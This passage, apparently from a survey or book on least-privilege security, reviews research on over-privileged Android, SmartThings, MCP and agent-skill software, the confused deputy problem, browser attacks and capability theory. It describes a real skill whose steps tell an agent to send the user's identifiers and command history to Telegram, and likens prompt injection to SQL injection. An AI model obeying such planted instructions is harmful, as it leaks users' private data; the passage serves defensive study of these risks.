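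| Permanent access | 12 (8%) | Scanning incoming text messages for viruses |
| Nothing to do with the app's main purpose | 11 (8%) | Advertising |
| Unclear | 20 (14%) | – |

They concluded that only five of the 100 apps needed permanent access, after allowing for schedules and for apps that could let the system display a calendar or messages instead of reading these themselves.

This finding seems to conflict with the week of phone logs, in which most requests came from apps that nobody was using, because the two studies counted different things. Roesner and colleagues counted each kind of access once per app and set aside uses such as advertising, while the logs counted every request, so one app that checks the phone's location all night adds thousands of entries. Many of the logged requests probably served no function the user would recognise, and gadgets would have stopped them. Others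 were probably useful background work, such as keeping files up to date, and it is hard to tell from the 8% figures how much of a phone's activity such work makes up.

The researchers also surveyed users about what apps can do. In a group of 139, more than 40% wrongly believed that an app could see the clipboard only when they pasted from it. In a second group of 186, most thought that an app could use the camera or send text messages only when they pressed the relevant button. Most believed that an app could get their location without a button press, but most also thought that it shouldn't be able to. Both groups were mostly men, and nearly all of the second had used a smartphone, so they were hardly typical. Still, gadgets would make the phone behave as many of these people assumed it did or thought it should.

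The researchers judged that their design would rule out 36 of 44 published security flaws in Chrome, and 25 of 26 in Firefox, that involved access to the user's own data and devices. This was a theoretical analysis of a system they had built themselves. The extra work for developers looked modest, since adapting Microsoft Word took about 145 lines of code, and roughly three quarters of the existing buttons they examined needed no customisation beyond colour or size.

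A dishonest app could still trick someone into pressing a real gadget. The paper's example is a tic-tac-toe game whose circles are buttons that share the player's location. Roesner and colleagues also do not address what an app does with data it has properly received, so an app could send an advertiser a photo that the user took on purpose.

### When no single act picks out the object

This method works well for files and photos because the user selects one item at the moment of access. But if she tells the mail assistant in January to file her invoices every month, she can't select June's invoices because they don't exist yet.

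For such standing tasks, Roesner and colleagues suggest schedule gadgets, which could let the user allow a backup every 12 hours or a text message when she reaches a certain place. These gadgets determine when the program may act, but not always what it may act on. For invoices, she could choose a mail folder once and let the assistant read whatever arrives there, but then anyone who can get a message into the folder partly controls what the assistant reads.

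Schedules don't cover unusual triggers either. In one of the survey's scenarios, an app sends a text message after a missed call, and 62% of respondents thought it could send messages only then. But it could send them at any time, because Android recorded the permission without the condition. In the researchers' design, an app that reacts to such events would need permanent access, with extra confirmation from the user, closer review by the app store and a control panel where the user can withdraw that access.

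Requests that cover many objects raise a different problem. A search tool or disk utility needs access to the whole disk, and Yee concedes that nobody could pick the files one by one. He suggests that the user install such programs in a special folder, which would give them full access. The user would be acting deliberately, but would still be granting broad and lasting access before any particular task, much like with Android's old list.

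Sometimes the system can handle a search instead of the program that needs the results. In the system that Roesner and colleagues built, the user can type a query into the system's file picker, which collects results from the apps that hold her content. The requesting app receives only the item she selects. This would work for the invoices if a plain search for "invoice" found them. But if the assistant's main job is to tell invoices from receipts or advertisements, it still has to read the candidates first.

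Ordinary language is harder still to turn into a permission. Some spoken commands can work as grants, and Roesner and colleagues give the example "Take a picture". The operating system's maker ties that phrase to one permission in advance and makes sure that no other meaning conflicts with it. "Save this month's invoices" doesn't work this way, because something has to work out which messages it refers to. An agent that does this chooses the messages itself, so it needs permission to open any message it might choose. It is in the same position as cp, except that cp is given the names of the files.

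Even an act as simple as a double click can be too vague to serve as a grant, and a sentence leaves far more open to interpretation. In Yee's example, a double click can either open a document or start a program, so users who only wanted to read an attachment ended up running it. The worms MyDoom, Netsky and Sobig spread this way.

The agent could show the user the messages it has picked and wait for her to confirm them. This is still a prompt, but it is better than "Allow access to mail?" because she can compare the list with what she meant. It works for a dozen invoices, but she is unlikely to check two hundred. The agent also has to read her mail before it can produce the list. Alternatively, a separate program could derive the permissions from her sentence before the agent reads anything. That program would still have to guess what she meant, but no message in her mailbox could influence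 the guess.

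## Permissions and purposes that the user does not see

A program's author writes the permission request that the user answers. The author also decides what the program does with its permissions and whose code it contains, and the user can rarely check either.

### Permissions that a program never uses

A program is *over-privileged* if it holds more permissions than it needs. Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, measured how common this was among Android apps. Android's documentation gave the required permissions for only 78 methods, the calls through which an app uses the system, so they modified Android 2.2 to log every permission check, ran thousands of its methods through automated tests, and found requirements for 1,259. Their tool, Stowaway, then worked out from an app's compiled code which calls it might make, and compared the permissions those calls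 required with the ones the app requested.

Stowaway flagged 323 of 900 apps (36%) as having unnecessary permissions. In a separate sample of 40 apps, it flagged 18, and a manual check confirmed 17 of them, so the true share was probably about a third. Among the flagged apps that the tool could analyse fully, 56% had one unnecessary permission and only 6% had more than four.

Felt and colleagues concluded that most developers were trying to request the right permissions but made mistakes. The permissions for checking the network and checking the Wi-Fi have similar names, and developers often requested both when they needed only one. Some copied bad advice from message boards or forgot to remove a permission they had used for testing. Others misunderstood how apps work together. Of the apps that requested permission to use the camera without needing it, 81% had the phone's own camera app take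 the picture. Such an app already has the authority to obtain a photo through the camera app, so it needs no permission to use the camera itself.

Developers also had a reason to deliberately request permissions they didn't yet need. Android didn't automatically install an update that requested more permissions, so a developer planning a later feature could avoid the delay by requesting its permission from the start. Felt and colleagues mention this incentive but don't estimate how many developers acted on it.

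On some platforms, even a careful author can't avoid requesting more permissions than an app needs. In *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications*, Fernandes, Jung and Prakash (2016) examined the source code of 499 apps for Samsung's SmartThings, a system that controls door locks, lights and other household devices. SmartThings grouped related commands into "capabilities" (unrelated to the unforgeable references described earlier). An app that only locked doors had to request a group that also contained "unlock". As a result, 276 apps (55%) held commands or readings that they never used.

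The grant widened again at installation. When the user chose a device for the app, the app received every group the device supported, including those it hadn't requested. At least 213 apps (43%) gained unused groups this way. This is a low estimate, because the researchers assumed each user owned the devices with the fewest functions.

Fernandes and colleagues found 68 apps that relied on excess access, using commands from groups they had never requested. One played music through a speaker when a door opened, and also switched the speaker on and off. If its developer had requested the switch separately, the user would have had to pick the same speaker on two identical screens. The platform can't narrow its grants without breaking apps like this that are already in use.

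### Permission lists for agents

Agents get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets servers describe their tools and agents find and call them. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, analysed 2,562 MCP applications and found network functions in 1,438 of them and system functions in 1,237. An MCP tool can inherit broad rights on the machine where it runs. But these counts don't measure over-privilege, because they only show what the tools use, and a search tool, for example, has to use the network. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes one way that excess permissions can build up. Developers request more permissions as they add features, and keep them after removing the features.

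An *agent skill* is a folder of written instructions for an agent, often with scripts, and the agent follows them with whatever rights its session already has. The skill's author can name tools in the header of the instruction file, in what looks like a permission list. In at least one major agent, this list only lets the agent use those tools without asking the user first, and every other tool remains available.

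Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, compared these lists with the contents of 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. A language model read each skill's files and inferred what the skill could have an agent do. Half could run shell commands, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could read credentials such as passwords. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 listed any tools. Among those 770, 59% left out something the skill could do, 39% listed something it didn't need, and some did both.

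On Android, by contrast, the usual error was to request too many permissions. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. An Android app stops working properly if its author leaves out a permission it needs, while a skill works just as well with an incomplete list. For skills, an excessive list is riskier than an incomplete one because it removes prompts that the user might have wanted, whereas an incomplete list leaves the prompts in place for the tools it omits.

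These figures need some caution because three of the five authors work for the company that built the scanner, and nobody outside the company has tested it. "Could" means only that a model found evidence in the files. When an agent ran nearly all the skills in a sandbox, only about one in twelve was seen to run a shell command, though a single run covers little of what a skill can do.

The scanner labeled 5.4% of the skills malicious or suspicious. Four in five of the skills it rated most dangerous to have on a machine received neither label. A skill can also request too much access without malicious intent. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports 94 skills that request far more access than their stated function requires. Its invented example is a skill that fixes code style but requests permission to read and write every file and contact any website.

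### Comparing a description with the code

Stowaway treats a permission as needed if any call in the code might require it, whatever the call is for, so it would not flag an app that reads the location only for advertising. Researchers look for purposes that the user doesn't know about by comparing what a program is supposed to do with what its code does.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, did this for the tools on 2,214 servers. An agent picks a tool by its name, input format and description, without seeing the code, so a wrong description misleads the agent as well as the user. The researchers call a tool inconsistent if at least one of these conditions holds:

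- claimed function ≠ actual function
- actual effects ⊈ disclosed effects

The symbol ⊈ means "are not all contained in". The effects are lasting changes to the system, heavy use of resources, and sending data elsewhere. A tool that searches local files as promised but also uploads the search term meets the second condition. The condition applies in one direction only, so a tool that warns about an upload it never makes does not meet it.

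Their checker, which relies on a language model, works in four steps:

1. It collects a tool's description and the code behind it, including helper functions.
2. It asks the model whether the description matches the code.
3. In a separate prompt, it asks the model to look for mismatches.
4. If the two answers conflict, a third prompt has the model weigh the reasons given for each.

The wording of the question greatly affected the checker's accuracy. The researchers tested the checker on 400 real tools, including 197 that they had confirmed by hand as inconsistent. The question in step 2 alone caught 47% of the inconsistent tools. The question in step 3 caught all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. All four steps together caught 97%, and 4% of their alarms were false.

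Of the 17,030 tools that had both a description and code to check, 1,907 (11%) had a description that didn't match the code. The most common fault, at 35%, was a description that included something the code couldn't do. Only about a quarter of the inconsistent tools had undisclosed effects. One tool, described as converting a "local" PDF file into text, uploaded the file to an outside service. Another was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange, but its code placed the order straight away.

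This kind of comparison can't establish what an author intended. The PDF tool's author may have wanted to collect people's files, or may have switched to an outside service and forgotten to update the description. The tool's code also doesn't show what the outside service does with a file. And because the comparison relies on the author's own description, a tool counts as consistent if the description discloses an upload that the user would refuse, even if she never reads that disclosure.

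Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, use the user's request as the standard instead. One of their examples is a real skill called "deep-work", meant to record periods of concentrated work on the user's own computer and chart them. When the user asks for last week's chart, the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to someone on the messaging service Telegram, and to collect and send out the computer's identifiers, network settings and command history.

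SkillScope classes a sensitive action as over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorise it or if the task can be done without it. To test whether the task needs the action, it reruns the skill without it and checks that the result still meets the request. An action such as sending a report can therefore be acceptable when the user asks for it and excessive when they don't.

Wu and colleagues found at least one over-privileged action in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or about 10%. The tests used requests generated from each skill's own steps, so the result doesn't show how often such actions occur in ordinary use. Users may also want some actions that a task doesn't require. If an agent makes a backup copy before editing a file, the edit would have worked without it, but many users would be glad to have the copy.

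### Other people's code under the same grant

Most programs contain code from several authors. When an Android app tries to use a protected resource, the system checks whether the app has permission, regardless of who wrote the code that made the request. If a map app may read the user's location, so may an advertising library inside it, even if the user has never heard of the library's author.

Skills also bring in outside code, usually without *pinning* it (tying it to a particular version). Of the 2,871 skills that Pandey and colleagues found to depend on other software, 2,830 had at least one unpinned dependency. The agent may therefore run code that didn't exist when the user installed the skill. In 75 cases, a dependency came from an address that an outsider might be able to take over. Pinning prevents silent replacement, but it also delays security fixes until the author updates the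 pinned version.

Updates can change the main program in the same way. In 2011, Android held back an update only if it requested more permissions. An author could start using an existing permission for a completely different purpose, and the update would still install automatically. The same applies if the author sells the app, because the new owner's first update runs with the permissions that users granted to the previous owner.

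### A battery monitor that learns door codes

A program's behaviour can even change without an update. Fernandes and colleagues demonstrated this with a SmartThings app that reported battery levels and requested only the battery group. They tested it with a real door lock, and the attack went as follows:

1. At installation, SmartThings shows the user her battery-powered devices. She selects the door lock, and the app receives all of the lock's functions and event messages.
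2. Later, she sets a new door code with a separate lock-management app.
3. SmartThings' own software for the lock announces the change in an event message, which contains the code in plain text.
4. The battery monitor reads the message and sends the code to the attacker by text message, through a SmartThings service that lets any app write to any number.

The lock-management app only set the code, as the user wanted, but SmartThings' software passed the code to every app with any access to the lock.

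The battery monitor's source code didn't show the theft openly either. The app appeared to send its readings to a website that charted them, and the website's replies determined which of the app's functions ran next. Some replies made it read battery levels and others made it steal door codes. Whoever controlled the website could switch between the two at any time without changing the app's code or the user's grant.

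The researchers also surveyed 22 SmartThings users. More than 70% said they would be interested in a battery monitor and would give it access to a door lock, but only 14% thought it could obtain the lock's codes.

### Limits inside a program

SmartThings could have stopped this attack by giving the app only the battery readings. Developers can also apply least authority inside a program by giving each part its own permissions. A malicious library then gets only the permissions of the part it belongs to, as long as the parts can't tamper with one another's memory. Separating permissions doesn't help when a single part legitimately needs both private data and network access, as the mail assistant does.

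Evidence from cloud software suggests that few developers set such limits. A *serverless* application consists of small functions that a cloud provider runs when something calls them. Its developer can set permissions for the whole application or for each function separately. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compares the permissions in 789 of these applications with those their functions seemed to need. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The mean number of permissions was 683, largely because a wildcard entry, such as "every operation on this service", counts as all the permissions it covers.

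Only 52 of the applications used per-function policies, while 699 relied entirely on a shared one. The estimated excess was 41% with per-function policies and 74% with shared ones. Some of this difference may be because developers who write separate policies are more careful in general.

Separate policies also take more work, because a developer has to find out what each function needs and keep every policy current as the code changes. A missing permission may break a feature that runs only once a year. Wildcards avoid such failures, which is probably a large part of why developers use them.

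SmartThings restricted outside code more strictly. Its apps couldn't load external libraries, so no library could inherit their permissions. They also couldn't define their own classes or start parallel tasks, both common in programming. The battery monitor broke none of these rules, because its author had written the harmful code himself and the platform had given the app excess access.

For agent tools, such limits are mostly at the research stage. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite work that found MCP servers frequently run with broad access to the machine and proposed written policies to restrict them. SkillScope, by Wu and colleagues, limits individual actions by rewriting a skill so that an over-privileged action runs only when the user's request calls for it. In their tests, this prevented 89% of the over-privileged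 actions, and the agent still completed every legitimate task. With "deep-work", the agent would send the report to Telegram only if the user asked it to. A cloud provider enforces a function's policy whatever the function's code does, but where a skill's steps are written in prose, the restriction presumably works only if the agent follows the new wording.

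## Programs that hold authority from two sources

A program can do harm with a permission it needs, even if its author is honest and every part of its code works as intended. The standard example is a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) that overwrote the billing records of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, calls this a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier.

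### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. Each time it ran, it could write to two files:

- The debugging file was optional. The user typed its name when she started the compiler.
- The statistics file, (SYSX)STAT, recorded which features of the programming language people used. Its name was fixed in the compiler's code.

SYSX also contained the billing file, (SYSX)BILL, which the compiler had no reason to touch.

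The compiler ran with the user's rights, so it could open her debugging file. Those rights didn't cover the statistics file, so Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory. Then the following happened:

1. A user learned the name (SYSX)BILL and typed it as the name of the debugging file.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing.
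3. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the licence and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing information.

A *confused deputy* is a program that uses its own authority on an object named by someone who has no right to that object. For example, a user with no permission to write to a billing file could destroy it by giving its name to a compiler that did have permission.

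Hardy says the compiler's code became wrong when Tymshare added the licence, though no single line was wrong on its own. The part that wrote the debugging output opened whatever file the user named, which was harmless as long as only her own rights applied. To notice the problem, someone would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file, and Hardy adds that even then it isn't clear what they should have changed.

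The licence was also broader than necessary, since the compiler needed only one file in SYSX. A narrower licence would have protected the billing file, but a user could still have typed (SYSX)STAT and destroyed the statistics. Least authority limits the damage here but does not remove the fault, because the compiler still needs permission to write to the statistics file and could wrongly use that permission when writing the user's output. In the simplified version in *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller and colleagues, the compiler writes the billing records itself, so even a grant limited to the billing file would leave them exposed.

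### Five remedies

The compiler can't solve this problem by checking the file's name before opening it. It can't refuse all other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse SYSX either, because nobody had thought of that directory name when the programmer wrote the code, and a user with legitimate access to SYSX might want her output there. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would leave the other sensitive files unprotected, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one was added.

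Tymshare chose a second remedy, a system call that let a program "switch hats". The compiler could now open the debugging file with the user's rights alone and the statistics file with its licence alone, so a request to put debugging output in the billing file failed. But some programs needed more than two sets of rights, and the system controlled other things besides files, each by its own mechanism. The rules for opening a file had already become so complicated that Hardy's last written version needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". A programmer could also easily undo the protection by having the compiler try the user's rights first and its licence second. The compiler would then overwrite the billing file again. Miller and colleagues compare this mistake to trying every key on the ring at each door.

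The third remedy allows only what both the caller and the program may do. Let U be the files the user may write to and S the files in SYSX. The original compiler could write to U ∪ S, meaning everything in either set. If the system keeps only the rights that the user also has, the result is

(U ∪ S) ∩ U = U

This protects the billing file, which is in S but not in U. The statistics file is also in S but not in U, so the compiler can no longer record its statistics. The programmer could ask for an exception for that file, but then the compiler would again be switching between its two sources of authority.

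Hardy's own solution is the fourth, capabilities. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file and nothing else in SYSX. The user passes it a second capability, for the file that should receive the debugging output. She can't pass one for the billing file because she doesn't have one. The compiler writes each kind of output through the capability meant for it, and doesn't need file names.

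The fifth remedy is *provenance tracking*, in which the system labels each value with the least privileged principal that influenced it. Before a write, the system checks the labels on both the destination and the data. The name (SYSX)BILL came from the user, who may not write to that file, so the system refuses the write. But the statistics are also influenced by the user, since they describe her source code, so the system would refuse to record them too unless the programmer explicitly exempted that step.

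| Remedy | User names the billing file | Compiler updates its statistics | User with rights in SYSX names a file there |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Overwritten | Works | Works |
| Refuse names in SYSX | Refused | Works | Wrongly refused |
| Switch identities | Refused | Works | Works |
| Allow only what both may do | Refused | Wrongly refused | Works |
| Pass capabilities | She has no capability to pass | Works | Works |
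| Track provenance | Refused | Works only with an exemption | Works |

Switching identities does as well as capabilities in this table only if the programmer picks the right identity for every request. With capabilities, the user gives the compiler the right to use a file by choosing it, so the compiler has no identity to pick.

### The intersection rule on phones

The third remedy is attractive because it requires nothing from the deputy's programmer. Java and Microsoft's .NET use a version of it called *stack inspection*. When code attempts a protected operation, the system checks the permissions of everything in the current chain of calls. This check misses untrusted code that has finished running but left its results behind. Abadi and Fournet's *Access Control Based on Execution History* therefore proposes making a program's rights depend on all the code that has run so far.

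Android allowed a practical test of the same idea, because each app has its own permissions and can send requests to other apps. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) takes its title from the case it studied, in which an app uses a permission on behalf of another app that lacks it. The study examined 872 apps: the 16 that came with Android 2.2, 756 popular free ones and 100 popular paid ones. Of these, 320 (37%) held sensitive permissions and had an entry point that any other app could use without a permission.

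These 320 apps were at risk but not necessarily vulnerable, since an open entry point may not lead to anything sensitive. To find vulnerabilities, the researchers searched the system apps for paths from an open entry point to a protected operation, then tried to exploit them. They built working attacks on 15 vulnerabilities in 5 of the 16 system apps, and the user would have seen no sign of any of these attacks. For example, an app with no permissions could make the Settings app turn Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking on and off. Another attack made the clock app sound an alarm until the user shut the app down. The search tool missed some kinds of path, so the system apps probably had more vulnerabilities. The researchers didn't attack the other at-risk apps, so the study doesn't show how many of the 320 were vulnerable.

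Their defence, *IPC Inspection*, applies the intersection rule to messages between apps. When a requester R sends a message to a deputy D, the system changes D's permissions as follows:

permissions of D after the message = permissions of D before it ∩ permissions of R

If D then sends a request to a third app, that app's permissions shrink to match D's reduced set. The system normally starts a separate copy of D to handle the request, so the copy the user is working with keeps its permissions. A reply from D to R doesn't reduce R's permissions, because many legitimate apps would stop working if it did. Some attacks through replies therefore remain possible.

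IPC Inspection stopped every attack the researchers had found, but it also interfered with legitimate apps, much as it would with the compiler's statistics. Beer Cloud, an app for finding bars that serve a given beer, used a separate barcode scanner to identify the bottle. Because Beer Cloud had no camera permission, the scanner would lose its own camera permission while scanning for Beer Cloud. This would add no security, because the scanner already asked the user before using the camera. To keep working, Beer Cloud would have to request the camera permission, which would also let it take pictures by itself. ScrobbleDroid, which posts the songs a user plays to a website, would need four more permissions. Of 20 randomly chosen apps, 11 deliberately served other apps or used their services, so their developers might have had to make changes.

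The intersection rule is meant to stop apps from borrowing permissions, but it gives them a reason to request more. Felt and colleagues suggest that the system could instead ask the user to lend the requester a permission for one task, which would bring back the problems of permission prompts. The rule also blocks a useful kind of intermediary, one that gives its callers limited access to something they can't reach directly, such as Redell's revocable forwarder. Bob has no permission on Carol, so the rule would block every request he sent through the forwarder.

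Felt and colleagues rejected capabilities because a badly written deputy could still use its own capabilities instead of the requester's. They also thought developers had little reason to be careful, since the harm doesn't affect the deputy. They rejected full provenance tracking because it would make programs more than ten times slower and would probably restrict them far too much.

### The browser as a deputy

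A web browser also acts for more than one party, since it sends both the requests the user makes and those made by the pages she visits. When she logs in to a site, the site usually stores a *cookie* in her browser, a small piece of data that identifies her session. The browser traditionally adds this cookie to every later request to the site, whether she or a page caused it. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* compares the browser to Hardy's compiler, which could not specify whose authority it was using.

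*Cross-site request forgery* exploits the automatic cookie:

1. The user logs in to her bank, and the browser stores the bank's cookie.
2. She opens a hostile page, which contains a hidden form addressed to the bank, ordering a payment.
3. Code on the page submits the form.
4. The browser adds the cookie, and the bank carries out the payment as if she had ordered it.

In *clickjacking*, the hostile page loads the bank's real page in a transparent frame and places it over a game. The browser fetches the bank's page with the cookie, so its buttons work. The user clicks on what looks like the game, and her click lands on one of the bank's buttons. The hostile page could also do this without a transparent frame, by waiting until she is about to click and then sending the browser to the page with the dangerous button.

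In both attacks, the hostile page chooses the address and the browser supplies the user's authority. Waterken therefore argues against fixing clickjacking by restricting frames or transparency. It prefers to extend a common defence against forged requests, in which the bank puts an unguessable secret in each genuine form and rejects requests without it. A hostile page can't read the bank's pages, so it can't learn the secret. Putting such a secret in a page's address would also protect the page's buttons, because an attacker who doesn't know the address can't load the page.

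Close's *Web-key* turns this into a general convention for web addresses that both designate an object and carry permission to use it. Such an address works much like a capability, though anyone who sees it can use it. Most sites instead restrict what other sites can do. Browsers can now omit cookies from many requests that other sites start, and a site can forbid others to load its pages in frames. These measures stop the common forms of both attacks, but browsers still automatically send the cookie with any request that appears to come from the site itself.

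### Three parties and one storage service

Tyler Close made a more general claim in *ACLs Don't* (2009). He argued that access control lists can't produce correct decisions when more than two principals interact, because messages don't retain the information those decisions need. Close (2009) gave a worked example on a mailing list about web standards. A photo site and a printing site both keep files with the same storage service, which decides what to allow by checking which site sent the request. An honest print job goes like this:

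1. The photo site asks the printing site for a new print job.
2. The printing site creates a file called job123 at the storage service, gives the photo site permission to write to it, and sends back its address.
3. The photo site tells the storage service to copy photo123 into job123.

In step 2, a dishonest printing site could send back the address of photo456, another of the user's photos. The photo site would then tell the storage service to copy photo123 over photo456. Because the photo site has permission to write to both job123 and photo456, the service would allow this, and the user would lose photo456.

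Ian Hickson, who edited the HTML standard, objected that the photo site had simply trusted hostile input. Close asked in reply which check it should have made. The site could refuse to print into any of the user's own photos, which would work in this case. But this is name checking again, and the site would need an up-to-date list of everything it may write to that the printing site should not be able to choose.

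The intersection rule doesn't solve this either. If the storage service required both sites to have permission for the whole request, it would protect photo456, which the printing site can't write to. But it would also refuse the legitimate job, assuming the printing site has no permission to read photo123. The service would have to know which site supplied each address, and the request doesn't include this information.

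A browser also can't always reconstruct who was involved. Close, in a message quoted by van Kesteren (2009), points out that several small programs from different authors may run in the same page. The browser treats them all as one site, so a list of the sites involved wouldn't show which program supplied an address.

Close's claim holds for access lists that depend only on the sender's identity, as in his example. It doesn't hold for every possible system with access lists, because a system could also record who supplied each address, as provenance tracking does. With web-keys, the service wouldn't need that record. The printing site would return an address containing the secret for job123, and it couldn't return a working address for photo456 without knowing that photo's secret.

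### What capabilities prevent

The argument for capabilities depends on the requester's control over which permissions apply to a request. Miller (2009), on the same mailing list, gives two conditions for avoiding confused deputies. A request should use only permissions that the requester has, and only those that the requester chooses to include. The compiler's request met the first condition because the compiler had permission to write to the file. It failed the second because the operating system applied that permission without the compiler choosing to include it, even though it was in the compiler's interest for the request to be refused.

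*Capability Myths Demolished* adds the stronger condition that nobody can designate an object without having authority over it. A malicious party then can't name an object they have no right to use, so attacks that depend on naming one can't occur. Miller and colleagues don't claim that the condition makes every deputy safe, and they write that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs.

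Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, put the claim to a formal test. They defined a small programming language in which each piece of code runs for a principal and each memory location has an owner. They gave this language two sets of rules:

- *Access control:* the system checks the principal's rights when the code writes to a location.
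- *Capabilities:* the system prevents the code from even obtaining a reference to a location that its principal may not write to.

They proved that both sets of rules prevent unauthorised direct writes, but access control allows strictly more programs. For example, it lets code pass along a reference it may not use itself.

They then defined what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks. Suppose the attacker wants to change location r, and that after the attacker's code and the deputy have run, r contains the value v. The deputy is safe if at least one of these conditions holds for every such location and result:

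1. *No control:* r ends up containing v whatever code the attacker runs.
2. *Direct write:* the attacker could have written v to r without the deputy.

This definition fits Hardy's compiler well. Both conditions fail because the contents of the billing file depend on what the user does, and she couldn't have written them herself. Capabilities prevent the attack because she can't supply a reference to the billing file.

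But capabilities don't stop every attack under this definition. In the simplest counterexample, an attacker may write to location a but not to location b, and the deputy copies a into b:

b := a

If the attacker puts 42 or 41 in a, b ends up with that value, so the first condition fails. The second fails too, because the attacker can't write to b directly. Yet the attacker never supplied a reference to b. The deputy used its own capability for b, as its programmer intended.

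Rajani and colleagues call this *implicit designation*, as opposed to the *explicit designation* in the compiler story, where the attacker names the target. Their practical example is SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a website changes a command the site sends to its database. (Prompt injection, through text that a language-model agent reads, is similar in this respect.) In another of their counterexamples, the deputy writes 41 or 42 depending on a setting the attacker controls, so even the value doesn't come directly from the attacker.

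Taken literally, the definition also rules out the compiler's statistics, because a user with no right to write to the statistics file can still change them by writing a program with unusual features. Rajani and colleagues handle such cases with *endorsement*. A programmer can mark a piece of code as deliberately acting on somebody else's input, which exempts it from the definition. In their version of the example, the compiler calculates a bill from the user's source code, and the programmer endorses that step. Endorsement does not establish that the calculation is correct, so somebody still has to check it.

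Their main theorems describe how far each remedy goes:

- Capabilities prevent all these attacks if neither the deputy's unendorsed code nor the initial memory contains a reference to anything the attacker wants to change but may not write to.
- Tracking which values the code copies gives the same guarantee under a slightly weaker condition on the initial memory.
- Tracking all influence, including influence on which branch of the code runs, gives the guarantee without conditions.

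The condition for capabilities rules out any deputy with an unendorsed reference to something worth attacking, and Rajani and colleagues concede that this makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Full tracking stopped all five attacks in their ten test programs, but it also blocked two of the five harmless programs. They built these programs to illustrate differences between the methods, so the proportions don't show how often full tracking would interfere with ordinary software.

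### Which attacks count

The dispute over whether capabilities solve the problem is partly about what counts as a confused deputy. Karp (2026) started a mailing-list thread, *Confused deputy*, by asking for a proof that capability systems exclude the vulnerability. In that thread, he defined a confused deputy as one that uses its permissions on a resource somebody else designated. Under this definition, the program that copies a into b doesn't qualify, because the deputy's own code designates b. Rajani and colleagues' result therefore doesn't refute the narrower claim in *Capability Myths Demolished*, and they agree that capabilities stop attacks by explicit designation. The result does refute the broader claim that capabilities always prevent an attacker from using a deputy to change something the attacker couldn't change directly.

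Even under Karp's definition, a programmer can build a confused deputy in a capability system. In the same thread, William Leslie gave the example of a deputy that keeps its capabilities in a table and lets the client choose one. The compiler could have such a table, with entries for "STAT" and "BILL". If a user typed "BILL" as the destination for her output and the compiler looked it up there, it would again overwrite the billing file. This mistake is plausible because programs often have to accept names as plain text, for instance from a web form or a configuration file.

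Miller replied to Karp in July 2026 that a deputy is not vulnerable if it uses only capabilities to designate objects. He called this a severe restriction that many normal deputies don't meet, although he thinks most of them are safe anyway. In practice he uses a looser rule, that a deputy is probably safe if it doesn't engage in *rights amplification*, which means combining rights to gain access that none of them gives separately. Leslie's table comes close to this, because the client's text gives no access by itself but gives access to a file when the deputy combines it with the table. Miller calls his rule an informal heuristic, and he referred Karp to two doctoral theses for formal proofs. Karp found what he was looking for in one of them, Spiessens's *Patterns of Safe Collaboration* (2007).

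The mail assistant can be a confused deputy too. Suppose it names each PDF after the attachment it came from. A stranger could send an invoice called "tax-return.pdf", and the assistant would overwrite the user's file of that name if it was in the same folder. This could happen because the stranger chose the name and the assistant had permission to write there. If the assistant had a capability that could only create new files in the folder, the stranger's choice of name could no longer damage an existing file. But the capability wouldn't prevent implicit designation, because the stranger would still decide what the new file said, including the amount due and the account to pay.

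## Passing authority through a chain of programs

So far in the invoice task, the mail assistant has downloaded each invoice and sent it to the converter. Suppose the assistant's author changes this so that the converter fetches the attached invoices directly from the mail service. The mail service then receives a request for the user's private mail from a program she may never have heard of. It has to determine whether she allowed this and for which messages, and it should keep a record that she can check later.

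The converter's request has to include something that lets the mail service decide whether to allow it. This could be the user's password, a signed statement, or a *token*, which is a piece of data that a service accepts as proof of permission. The choice affects how much authority the converter gets, how easily the user can take it back, and whose name goes into the record.

### Lending the password

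The crudest method is impersonation, in which the user types her mail password into the assistant and the assistant passes it to the converter.

Close gives the example of a web application that only needs to read one of a user's mail folders. A password can't express that limit, so the application also gets the right to send mail in her name. Likewise, if she wants a friend to keep his own entry in her online address book up to date, she may have to give him access to her whole mail account.

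A user who gives several programs her mail password can't shut out one program without changing the password for all of them, and the mail service's log doesn't show which program deleted a message.

Software can also impersonate a user without knowing her password. An agent that works inside her browser sends her session cookies with its requests, so they look like hers unless the agent identifies itself. Some companies want to keep such agents off their sites, and American courts have considered whether the user's permission is enough when the company objects.

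### When the service objects

Power Ventures ran a website that combined a person's accounts on several social networks, and its users gave it their Facebook logins. In late 2008, it started a promotion in which users could click to have invitations sent to their Facebook friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network address, but Power switched to other addresses. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that Power had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, by continuing after it received the letter. The users' consent might have been enough until then. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can ban him even though the friend wanted him to open the box.

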